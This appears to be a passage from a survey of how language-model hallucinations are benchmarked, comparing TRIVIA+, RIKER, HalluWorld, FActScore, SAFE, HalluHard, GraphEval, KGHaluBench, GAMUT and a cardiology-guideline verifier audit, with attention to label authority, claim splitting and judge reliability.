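- answers from several models
- several subject areas.

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks they reviewed has all seven, so they built TRIVIA+, which does. It contains 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts. Annotators labelled each sentence "Supported", "Supplementary", "Not Mentioned" or "Contradicted". An answer counts as unfaithful if any of its sentences is labelled "Not Mentioned" or "Contradicted".

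The evidence for using natural hallucinations in benchmarks is strong. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector on each of several benchmarks. It reached an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written wrong answers on request, but only 0.66 on the natural errors in TRIVIA+ and 0.67 on those in RAGTruth. The requested errors evidently have a recognisable style, so a detector can score almost perfectly on them without being much use elsewhere.

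Using a model to supply the test labels can inflate a judge's score. A commercial model's labels matched the human ones on 74.9% of TRIVIA+ answers. A judge prompted with three examples scored 0.929 against the model's labels but only 0.692 against the human labels. The judge probably made many of the same mistakes as the model that supplied the labels.

A benchmark could have all seven properties and still leave the Sherlock Holmes case undecided. The list mainly covers which answers to collect and how to label them, with little on what gives the labels their authority. TRIVIA+ itself avoids most of this difficulty by testing only faithfulness. A supplied text determines every label, and the benchmark doesn't test whether that text is true.

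In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025), Norman, Rivera and Hughes define a hallucination as a statement without qualifying language that a capable expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. They argue that experts should be involved from the start of a dataset's creation, not just review it at the end.

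| | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Norman and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a hallucination | a false claim | a contradicted or unsupported sentence | an incoherent, incorrect or unverified statement |
| Authority | a specified, versioned world | the supplied text | a qualified expert |
| Conflicts between sources | stated policy | not on the list | left to the expert |
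| Claims not addressed | unknown, not counted | separate label, counted | counted if unverified |
| Hedged claims | kept separate | not on the list | exempt |

The case study had 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political consultant helped write the voting questions and answered them. The researchers wrote the medical questions and brought in a physician only to answer them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, answered the same questions, and an automatic system gave every answer a total hallucination score, where lower is better. On voting, the consultant scored 9.2 and the model 11.0. On medicine, the physician scored considerably worse than the model.

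The published averages explain why. Each voting answer's total is its density of factual claims minus its density of references to sources. The same calculation gives about 14.9 for the physician and 3.2 for the model. The physician made many claims and answered "med school" when the researchers pressed him for a source. He had cited nothing because doctors don't normally give patients citations.

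Norman and colleagues take this as support for involving experts early. It is only weak evidence about timing, because the two subjects differ in many other ways, and involving experts earlier would not have fixed a score that doesn't measure whether claims are true. It is better evidence that a framework should name the authority against which claims are checked. An evaluator who had compared the physician's statements with a particular clinical guideline would have had a reason for each label, and a physician could have warned in advance that ordinary medical speech would be penalized.

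Experts often charge several hundred dollars an hour, and knowledge of one field rarely transfers even to a neighbouring one. Norman and colleagues reply that this cost is tiny compared with that of training a model, and that many teams can reuse the same expert answers for successive models. Their argument is convincing for large developers, but less so for a hospital that wants to test one tool for one department on a much smaller budget.

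### Building the world first

Another way to get a complete authority is to invent the facts before writing any documents about them. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes one such method, RIKER. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and properties. Templates then turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, without a language model. The agent who closes a lease also appears in the matching sales report and has a staff evaluation, so a question can require several documents. The program calculates the answers from the database and scores most replies by matching names or numbers.

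The closed-world assumption is safe here because the database contains everything. Some questions are about a person whose name the program never used, and others are about the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause, so any specific answer is invented. The assumption would be less safe in a real archive, where the missing clause might be in a separate letter.

Questions about things that aren't in the documents expose a weakness that ordinary question sets can miss. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models this way. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air were almost equally good at finding facts in a single document (90% and 91%), but when asked about things that weren't there, Llama invented an answer 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%. The median model did so on about a quarter of these questions. With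 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested invented answers at least 10% of the time.

Even when the labels are certain, a rate based on few questions can be imprecise. In the earlier study, the shortest set of documents had only about 11 questions of this type, and Qwen3 Next 80B invented answers to 40.9% of them. The rate was 7.0% in the larger study, which had many more questions. Some of the fall is because the larger study reports each model's result at its best temperature (the setting that controls randomness), but Roig had already attributed the high figure to the small number of questions.

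It is less clear whether the results carry over to real documents. Roig generated four sets of documents with different names, dates and details. Overall accuracy varied by 1.5 points for the two best of the four models tested and by 6.1 points for the weakest, and the ranking stayed much the same. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a particular set of names, so evaluators can replace a set once models have trained on it. But all four sets came from the same templates, so they don't show how a model would handle a badly scanned lease with handwritten changes.

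Roig claims only that success on RIKER is necessary but not sufficient for success on real documents. Even the claim that it is necessary needs care, since an evaluator who had ruled out Qwen3 Next because of the 40.9% would have rejected one of the better models in the later study.

The related benchmark *HalluWorld* (2026) allows a partial test of carry-over because it has three different worlds. Liu, Gangal and colleagues built small grid maps with rooms and hazards, took positions from chess puzzles, and collected records of software work in a Linux terminal. Some questions test whether a model recognises that it lacks the evidence to answer. The chess world has no such questions because the board shows everything. The table gives hallucination rates for six models.

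| | Grid maps, all questions | Chess, all questions | Terminal, all questions | Grid maps, missing evidence | Terminal, missing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 3.4% | 39.4% |
| o4-mini | 7.4% | 5.7% | 14.2% | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% | 1.9% | 73.1% |
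| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% | 0.5% | 47.1% |
| GLM-5 | 14.3% | 56.9% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 33.7% |

GPT-5.5 did best in all three worlds, but the ranking of the other models changed from world to world. Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-4o and GLM-5 on the grid maps but did much worse than both in the terminal. GLM-5 made no errors on the grid questions with missing evidence, yet it failed a third of the terminal questions of that kind. Results carried over poorly even between two artificial tests by the same researchers, so a good score on grid maps is not much of a guide to how a model will handle medical records.

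The terminal labels are also less certain than the others. GPT-5.4 wrote those questions from records of changes to the files and rated how clearly each could be answered. Liu and colleagues kept only questions with the top rating, but GPT-5.4's judgment still helped decide which ones were labeled as having too little evidence. Some of GPT-5.5's 23.1% could therefore come from mistakes in the answer key.

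Invented worlds are particularly good for testing conflict policies, because the evaluator can create the conflict. On some grid maps, a sign contradicts what the model can observe, and the policy is to trust the observation. Even strong models partly relied on the sign. In chess, Liu and colleagues added a text code for the position that had two pieces swapped, and GPT-5.5's hallucination rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. An evaluator working with real documents would have to find such conflicts and then decide which source was right.

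HalluWorld and RIKER also differ from HaluEval in that their errors are natural. Their worlds are artificial, but nobody asked the models to hallucinate. Both lack the human-checked labels on Chen and colleagues' list, but this is hardly a fault for a chess position. A chess program reliably determines whether a pawn blocks a capture, whereas individual annotators on TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time after two rounds of training.

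### Can any authority be complete and neutral?

One objection to knowledge-driven frameworks is that their results are presented as a percentage measuring truth, when that percentage depends on the choice of source. Real subjects have no complete database to check answers against. Clinical guidelines leave out rare conditions, and Wikipedia covers some countries far better than others. Whoever chooses the source also chooses whose account counts as fact.

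Liu and colleagues agree that open-ended questions have no single complete reference world and that a conflict policy can be subjective when sources disagree. They reply that evaluators already make these choices, and that stating them lets other people interpret and compare the labels. Evaluators then aim to judge consistency with a specified source rather than absolute truth.

That is a good answer to the charge of hidden bias, but it doesn't remove the bias. The score can support the statement "four percent of claims contradict the 2026 edition of this guideline", but it can support "four percent of claims are false" only if the guideline is right about all of them. Leaderboard publishers will be tempted to report the first result as the second. One safeguard is to check the same claims against two authorities and report how many verdicts change. If few do, the choice of source matters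 little for that subject.

Some questions also have no single answer. A physician who hears about joint pain and morning stiffness may consider several diagnoses until test results arrive, and Norman and colleagues argue that the ground truth should stay unsettled in such cases. A framework can allow for this by storing a set of acceptable diagnoses and marking the choice between them as unknown.

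They are more confident about legal questions, such as whether someone can register to vote in California on election day, because the law defines one correct answer. They also describe expert knowledge as "evergreen", to be replaced only when the science, law or art changes. But election law can change between elections, so an expert's answer must specify the date and state it applies to, just as a database entry must.

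## How is an answer checked against documents or a knowledge graph?

Most knowledge-driven frameworks score an output in five steps. They split it into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, retrieve evidence for it, judge it against that evidence, and combine the verdicts into a score. A different choice at any step can change the score, even when the output is checked against the same documents or knowledge graph.

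### Ten claims about Mary Shelley

Suppose a model writes this short biography:

> Mary Shelley, the daughter of William Godwin and Mary Wollstonecraft, was born in London in 1797. She began *Frankenstein* near Geneva in 1816, writing mostly at night. It appeared anonymously in 1828, in three volumes.

The answer is checked against an encyclopedia article that gives the correct year of publication, 1818, but doesn't mention Shelley's working hours or the number of volumes. A language model usually splits and rewrites the answer, and here it might produce ten claims.

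| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Mary Shelley's father was William Godwin | supported |
| Mary Shelley's mother was Mary Wollstonecraft | supported |
| Mary Shelley was born in London | supported |
| Mary Shelley was born in 1797 | supported |
| Mary Shelley began *Frankenstein* near Geneva | supported |
| Mary Shelley began *Frankenstein* in 1816 | supported |
| Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* mostly at night | not addressed |
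| *Frankenstein* first appeared anonymously | supported |
| *Frankenstein* first appeared in 1828 | contradicted |
| *Frankenstein* first appeared in three volumes | not addressed |

The rewriting is necessary because "It appeared in 1828" doesn't identify what appeared, so the sentence is useless as a search query and can't be verified on its own. But if the program replaces "it" with the title of another novel, the verifier will check a claim the model didn't make, and later steps can't correct the error.

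Another program might split the text less finely, with one claim each for "born in London in 1797", the parents, the place and year of writing, and "anonymously in 1828". It would then produce six claims in total, of which three are supported, one is contradicted and two are not addressed.

A program searches the authority for passages that seem relevant to each claim. If it misses the sentence with the publication date, the verifier will label the claimed date "not addressed" even though the authority contradicts it. "Not addressed" can therefore mean either a gap in the authority or a failed search, which is another reason to save the retrieved passages.

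The last step is to combine the verdicts. Seven of the ten claims are supported, one is contradicted and two are not addressed. The hallucination rate is 10% if only contradicted claims count (the open-world assumption) and 30% if unaddressed claims count too (the closed-world assumption). With the coarser split, the same biography gets 17% or 50%. One of the unaddressed claims, that the first edition came out in three volumes, is true, so 30% overstates the share of false claims. The other, about writing at night, could be made up, so 10% may be too low.

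Some evaluators label the whole answer a hallucination if any claim fails. This rule is sensible when a single error could do harm, but it makes a sound answer more likely to be mislabelled the more claims it contains. If the verifier wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with ten sound claims has a 40% chance of being labelled a hallucination (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and an answer with 30 has a 79% chance.

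### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, helped establish this procedure. It splits a text, typically a biography, into "atomic facts", checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. The Shelley biography would score 70%.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues released SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) with the LongFact questions. SAFE uses Google instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model writes up to five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, then decides whether the results support the claim. The web covers far more than Wikipedia, but it has no fixed version, so a second evaluator may find different evidence a month later.

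SAFE can also miss evidence in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long article because, as Fan and colleagues point out, its search service returns only short extracts from each page. In one of their examples, a claim about leptoquarks (hypothetical particles) cited a real review article that supported it, but SAFE rejected the claim because the extracts showed only that the article was a general review.

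The questions have also become easy for strong models. OpenAI published results for seven of its models, from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 family, with web browsing switched off. Their hallucination rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts, 1.1% to 9.6% on its questions about specific objects, and 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore's prompts. When a model's true rate is around 1%, a few wrong verdicts per hundred claims can outnumber the real hallucinations.

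### HalluHard and the full text of sources

HalluHard was designed to be harder for models and to check claims more thoroughly. It has 950 seed questions, 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. The medical questions come from guidelines that were public before 2023, so the tested models could have seen the material in training.

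After the model being tested answers a seed question, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, then repeats this step once. Every question includan instruction to cite a source for factual claims. The judge then looks for support in the source the tested model chose, which makes the check more specific.

For law, research and medicine, the judge works as follows:

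1. A language model extracts the claims that come with a citation, and the evaluators sample five from each response.
2. The judge searches the web for each claim, in up to five rounds. It stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It opens the most promising pages and PDFs, divides them into blocks, and keeps about 1,500 words that seem most relevant.
4. It decides whether the cited work exists as described and supports the claim. If the judge can't decide, a model with its own search tool takes over.

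The judge's instructions for legal claims require full support, so an only partly supported claim fails. But the extraction step skips hedges and uncited statements, so a false sentence without a citation doesn't affect the rate. Models that follow their instructions should produce few such sentences.

Splitting a response into claims works badly for code, because a function that the model defined a few lines earlier looks invented when the judge sees only the line that uses it. Fan and colleagues therefore have the judge assess each coding response as a whole. As a result, the overall average combines a share of claims in the other three areas with a share of responses in coding.

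The table shows the hallucination rates for the two models tested both with and without web search. To save money, the researchers used only 100 of the seed questions in each area except coding.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
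| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Web search halved Opus's average but didn't help Opus with coding or GPT-5.2 with law.

On the research questions, search mainly reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a work that didn't exist or didn't match the details given, from 28.1% to 6.4%. Subtracting these figures from the overall rates gives the share of claims that cited a real work that didn't support them. With search, that share fell from about 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2 and from about 45% to 23% for Opus.

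A possible explanation from Fan and colleagues is that GPT more often cited research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Many of the papers are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from the links they retrieved. Some of Opus's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read. Such sources are useful to a general reader but less so to a researcher who needs the original paper.

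Hallucination rates rose in later turns of conversations about law, research and medicine. They fell in coding, probably because those conversations moved from broad requests to fixing particular functions. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first research answer reappeared in later turns.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students independently extracted and checked more than 120 claims from ten research responses. The work took about ten hours. The automatic extractor found every claim that the students found, as well as three valid ones that both had missed.

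The table shows how often each method agreed with the students' consensus labels. The last row compares the students with each other.

| | Does the cited work exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

HalluHard's judge did best on the harder question, at about a third of the cost of the OpenAI model. But the sample is so small that the judge's lead over SAFE is only six or seven claims. The percentages also include agreement by chance. If the judge and the students had each found 85% of the claims unsupported, which would be typical for research questions, they would agree on 74.5% by chance. Agreement of 87.9% would then give a kappa of about 0.53.

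In a second test of 100 legal claims, one person reviewed the judge's decisions and agreed with 86% of those about whether the source supported the claim. This evidence is weaker because the reviewer had seen the judge's decisions and may have been inclined to accept them.

Many of the disagreements were about how strict to be. One claim cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should ask struggling students guiding questions, and added two sample questions about physics. The judge rejected the claim because the sample questions weren't in the book, while the OpenAI model and the students accepted them as illustrations of Dweck's advice. The judge also rejected a genuine citation that gave the page range as 637–644 instead of 637–645.

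### Turning the answer into a graph

A claim written as a sentence can still contain several facts. A knowledge graph breaks information down further, into triples of the form (subject, relation, object), such as

(*Frankenstein*, author, Mary Shelley).

A knowledge graph is a collection of triples from E × R × E, where E is the set of people, things and values, and R is the set of relations. Triples that mention the same person or thing connect to form a network.

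An evaluator can use a graph to represent the answer, the authority or both. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson et al., 2024) uses one for the answer and keeps the authority as ordinary text. A language model turns the answer into triples. An entailment model then compares each triple with the source document and estimates the probability that the document does not support it. GraphEval flags any triple with a probability above 0.5 and labels the whole answer a hallucination if at least one triple is flagged.

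The user also sees which triples failed. For the Shelley biography, GraphEval could return (*Frankenstein*, first published in, 1828), so an editor would know to correct the year and leave the rest of that sentence alone. A single label for the whole biography would not show where the error was.

The graph also helps with pronouns, because "she" and "Mary Shelley" should become the same subject. Methods that check one sentence at a time can fail to identify who "she" is, and Sansford and colleagues think FActScore has this weakness too. Their method also takes fairly little computation, because it uses a large language model only once, to build the graph, and that model doesn't need the source document as input.

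Checking triples was tested on three sets of news summaries that people had already labelled for consistency with the article. SummEval has 1,600 summaries, and the two QAGS sets have 235 and 239. The same entailment models had higher balanced accuracy when given triples than when given the raw summary.

The summaries in these sets averaged between 18 and 63 words, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a long report, where locating errors would be most useful. The SummEval labels are also strict, because annotators rated consistency from 1 to 5 and any score below 5 counted as a hallucination.

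An extension called GraphCorrect prompts a language model to fix each flagged triple using the source, then puts the corrected information back into the text. Sansford and colleagues report that this corrects most hallucinations. However, they used automatic detectors both to find the errors and to judge the corrections, so both steps would miss an error that the detectors can't recognise.

### Asking questions from an existing graph

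Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, start instead with Wikidata, an existing public knowledge graph with about 118 million entries. A program picks a random entry, such as a person, company or painting, favouring less common types so that people don't dominate the test. It selects three facts about the entry and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that must include them. For example, one question about the actor Robin Williams requires his occupation, place of birth and children.

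A small language model first checks whether the reply declines to answer. If it doesn't, the program compares the reply with the Wikipedia description of the subject:

similarity = 0.7 × similarity of meaning + 0.3 × word overlap

If a reply's similarity score is below the cut-off, the program counts the reply as a hallucination about the whole subject and doesn't check its details. The older methods for short answers also used a similarity score with a fixed cut-off, but the task is easier here because the score is only used to tell whether two fairly long texts are about the same thing.

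If the reply passes, a language model turns each of the three triples into a sentence. An entailment model then checks whether the reply states that fact. The entailment model accepts 28% of the facts, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, determines the result for nearly all the rest. The two models contradict each other on about 1% of facts, and a third model determines the result for those.

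FActScore checks whether the claims in an answer appear in the reference source, while KGHaluBench checks whether three facts from the source appear in the answer. KGHaluBench therefore gives a reply that leaves out Williams's children the same mark as one that names the wrong children. It also gives full marks to a reply that states all three facts and adds an invented Nobel Prize.

Robertson and colleagues call the share of failed facts a hallucination rate, but it counts omissions as well as false statements and excludes any falsehood the researchers didn't ask about. The table shows this rate for four of the 25 models, along with the share of questions each model declined, the share of attempted replies that failed the comparison with Wikipedia, and accuracy adjusted for difficulty.

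| | Declined | Wrong subject | Facts wrong or missing | Adjusted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5% | 60.2% | 51.7% | 19.5% |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the 25 models. Larger models were much better than small ones at recognising the subject, but the gap was narrower for details. Even among the stronger models, about 40% of the replies that passed the first check had exactly one wrong or missing fact.

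The accuracy score gives a reply up to three points, one for each fact, and gives a refusal one point. A model that declined every question would score 33% before the adjustment for difficulty. Six of the 25 models scored lower than that after the adjustment.

Nine master's and doctoral students checked the method on 900 items. On the 405 items about individual facts, the method agreed with the students 87.7% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the judge used for comparison, agreed with them 79.2% of the time, but it was already an old model.

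The other 495 items tested whether a reply was about the right subject. The paper's introduction gives agreement of 79.2%, which is for a cut-off of 0.75. Robertson and colleagues prefer a cut-off of 0.70, where agreement is 78.0%, because it rejects fewer good replies. The published rates imply these counts:

| Cut-off | Good replies rejected, of 205 | Wrong-subject replies accepted, of 290 | Kappa |
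| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 55 | 48 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 11 | 98 | 0.57 |

The lower cut-off is reasonable because a reply about the wrong subject will usually fail the later check on facts. But it also changes the category in which some errors are counted. A model that confuses two people may appear to have identified the right person but got the details wrong.

### What triples leave out

Triples make relations explicit, which helps when two statements contain the same names. The true statement "Percy Shelley wrote the preface to *Frankenstein*" and the false statement "Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" would have a high word-overlap score, but their triples have different relations or different objects.

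Many statements don't fit into a triple of subject, relation and object. "Metformin is a common treatment for type 2 diabetes unless the patient has severe kidney disease" could become (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes). If the model got the exception wrong, the verifier would miss the mistake. Hedges can also disappear. "Shelley may have begun the novel in June" could become (Shelley, began the novel in, June), and the verifier would then reject a firmer claim than the model made.

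Some graphs can store such details. Wikidata can attach start and end dates to a statement that someone held an office. But Sansford and colleagues chose the simplest form of graph, without attached properties, so any date or condition has to fit into the text of the triple. KGHaluBench uses the subject's name and type, the relation, the value and a verb such as "is" or "was". Only the verb separately indicates when a fact was true, which may not be enough for a politician who held the same office twice.

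Gaps in a knowledge graph affect a check differently depending on whether it starts from the answer or from the graph. If an evaluator looked up an answer's claims in Wikidata, a missing entry would leave a true claim unconfirmed. KGHaluBench avoids this problem by asking only about facts that Wikidata contains, and it skips any subject with fewer than three suitable facts. The gaps therefore affect which questions models get. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata covers non-English and marginalised subjects less well, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model would handle them.

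### Why the share of supported claims rewards short answers

KGHaluBench does penalise omissions, although it classes them as hallucinations. An answer loses no marks for omissions under measures like FActScore's share of supported facts. The Shelley biography scored 70% because seven of its ten claims were supported. If the model had stopped after the first sentence, which makes four supported claims and doesn't mention *Frankenstein*, it would have scored 100%.

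Fan and colleagues argue that sampling five claims from each response reduces this problem. Sampling does stop long answers from dominating the results, but it still estimates the same share of supported claims, so a model can improve its score by making only safe claims.

GPT-5.2 doesn't seem to have improved that way on HalluHard's legal questions. With reasoning switched off, its answers yielded 1,267 claims to check, and 46.4% were hallucinations. At the highest reasoning setting, its answers yielded more claims, 1,477, and 25.7% were hallucinations.

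An evaluator could require a minimum number of supported claims, but a model could meet that target with trivial claims. To measure completeness properly, someone has to decide what a good answer should contain.

GAMUT does this for 1,813 questions that a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta describe how they wrote a rubric for each question. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web and drafted the rubrics, and trained annotators revised them and checked the sources.

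The main difficulty is that complete answers can differ. Suppose the question is which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, and the researchers find seven. A good answer should name some of them, but it doesn't matter which. The rubric therefore describes how the facts are related. It can contain single facts, lists where every item is required, lists where any few items are enough, steps that must come in order, and relationships between things.

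Fixed rules then turn this description into yes-or-no checks, because judge models are more consistent on simple questions. The seven dishes could have one check for naming at least two of them and a less important check for each dish. A process has a check for each step and another for the order of the steps. The average question has about 15 checks, in three groups. "Answer-Critical" checks cover what a correct answer must contain, "Valuable" checks cover what improves it, and "Context" checks cover background.

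A judge model gives each check one of four verdicts. Let M be the number of checks that the answer meets, P the number it partly meets, S the number it misses and C the number it contradicts. The score for each group is

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C).

Suppose a group has ten checks, and an answer meets six, partly meets one and misses three. It scores 6.5 / 10, or 0.65. If the answer states one of the missing facts incorrectly instead of omitting it, the score falls to 4.5 / 11, or about 0.41. A wrong statement therefore lowers the score much more than an omission does. The final score weights the Answer-Critical group at 0.6, the Valuable group at 0.3 and the Context group at 0.1.

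The table shows results for five of the 14 models tested in mid-2026.

| | Score | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7% | 12.6% | 54.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7 | 27.3% | 10.6% | 50.7% | 11.5% |

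An evaluator who counted only contradictions would rank GPT-4o above Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though GPT-4o missed more than half of the checks. Of the checks each model addressed, GPT-4o contradicted about 7% and Gemini about 6%. Counting only the checks a model met would also be misleading. Qwen3-VL 8B met nearly as many as GPT-4o, but it contradicted more than three times as many and scored less than half as much.

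Models lose some points because they fail to recognise the object in the photograph. When Chen and colleagues named the object in the question and removed the image, GPT-4o's score rose by 22 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by only 7. They describe the gain as roughly constant across models, which seems inconsistent with those two figures. The text-only version is the better test of how complete a model's knowledge is.

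Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics, judged the answers and ranked first. The judging seems fair, since Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking as a judge, with every score within two points. But the rubrics could still favour Gemini, because a model that drafts the list of important facts may be more likely to mention them when it answers, and the human annotators started from its draft. Chen and colleagues also compared their judge only with other judge models, so its agreement with human graders is unknown.

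GAMUT also does not penalize most invented details. Naming a dish outside the list of seven does not change the score, which is fair if it is a genuine eighth dish, but the same rule applies if the dish is made up. An evaluator who wants answers to be both complete and accurate would have to check the extra claims separately.

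## How often is a flagged claim really false?

Most evaluators who check claims against a body of knowledge treat all flagged claims as false and all accepted claims as true, because testing the verifier means having people review its verdicts one by one. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had people review every flagged claim in a set of answers about heart disease and found that fewer than half were hallucinations.

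The researchers drew on an unusually good body of knowledge, four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines published between 2021 and 2025 on valve disease, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), diseases of the heart muscle, and prevention. They turned the relevant sections into 627 structured records and checked them by hand against the guidelines. They also prepared 160 questions, 100 about patients from published case reports and 60 about facts such as thresholds. A practising internist reviewed and approved every question.

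OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions not to hedge. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each general medical claim with five passages retrieved from the records. It then labelled each one supported, refuted or unverifiable. A flagged claim here is one labelled "refuted".

Masimov and colleagues tried four ways of retrieving the passages and ran everything three times, so the verifier could flag the same claim up to 12 times. It raised 606 flags on 160 distinct claims. (It is a coincidence that this is also the number of questions.)

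### Four kinds of flag

The researchers sorted the 606 flags into four classes.

| What the audit found | Flags | Share | Source of the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True hallucination | 284 | 46.9% | the answer |
| Verifier error | 235 | 38.8% | the verifier |
| Correct by another source | 50 | 8.3% | gaps in the records |
| Correct by another guideline version | 37 | 6.1% | the edition used for checking |

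One of the guidelines defines an atrial high-rate episode, a burst of fast beating in the upper chambers of the heart, as at least 170 beats per minute. An answer that puts the threshold at 175 contradicts the guideline and contains a true hallucination. If an answer correctly says 170, but the verifier refutes it based on a passage about a different heart-rate limit, that is a verifier error. To avoid such errors, the verifier has to check whether a passage is about the same patients and measurement as the claim.

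A flagged claim can be correct according to another source. For example, a dose might appear on a drug's official label but not in the guideline. Better coverage would prevent this kind of flag, but it is also partly a verifier error. The verifier was instructed to refute a claim only if a passage clearly contradicted it, so it should have labeled the dose unverifiable.

Scoring stroke risk in atrial fibrillation is an example of a version mismatch. The ESC's 2020 guideline used a score that gives women an extra point, but the 2024 edition recommends one that doesn't. An answer that adds the point agrees with the 2020 edition but contradicts the 2024 one.

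Masimov and colleagues don't count version mismatches as hallucinations. This is reasonable for their test, because GPT-5.4's instructions specified "ESC guideline knowledge" but no edition. A doctor who needs current advice would probably count them, which would raise the share of correct flags from 47% to 53%.

Most of the true hallucinations were nearly correct. Of the 59 distinct ones, 25 had a wrong number and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cited part of a guideline for something it didn't contain.

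### Precision and recall

A verifier's precision is the share of its flags that are actual hallucinations, and its recall is the share of all hallucinations that it flags. The table gives both for the four retrieval set-ups, with recall measured against the 59 distinct hallucinations.

| Retrieval set-up | Flags | True hallucinations | Precision | Recall, average single run | Recall, three runs combined |
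| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large passages, such as whole tables | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71% |
| Small passages, such as single recommendations | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71% |
| Small passages from the right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 37.9% | 73% |
| Small passages from the right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 41.2% | 80% |

Searching only the right section worked best on every measure. But the six-point gap in precision between the best and worst set-ups could easily be due to chance, with about 150 flags in each and many of them repeating the same claim. The best set-up also relies on knowing which section each question came from, and even then about half of its flags were wrong.

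A single run missed most of the known hallucinations, and combining three runs nearly doubled recall. But GPT-5.4 wrote new answers for each run. If the verifier flagged a wrong threshold in one run but not in the next, it may have missed the error the second time, or the new answer may not have contained it. The recall figures therefore mix changes in the answers with changes in the verdicts.

They also overestimate overall recall, because the 59 hallucinations include only those that the verifier flagged at least once. Combining every run and set-up would therefore give a recall of 100% by construction.

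Combining runs also collects more false flags. Of the 160 distinct claims flagged, 59 (37%) were true hallucinations. This is lower than the precision of any single set-up because the verifier tended to flag real errors under more than one set-up. Of the claims flagged under all four set-ups, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. Repeated flags are therefore a useful but unreliable sign of a real error.

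### Does a judge repeat its verdicts?

A judge model's verdicts can vary even when its inputs are fixed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, with the temperature set to 0 to limit randomness. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 prompts, and its average rate of changed verdicts was 6.4%.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found a much higher rate in a similar test. An identical rerun changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts, although the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. The researchers deliberately chose two evenly matched models, so many of the comparisons were probably close.

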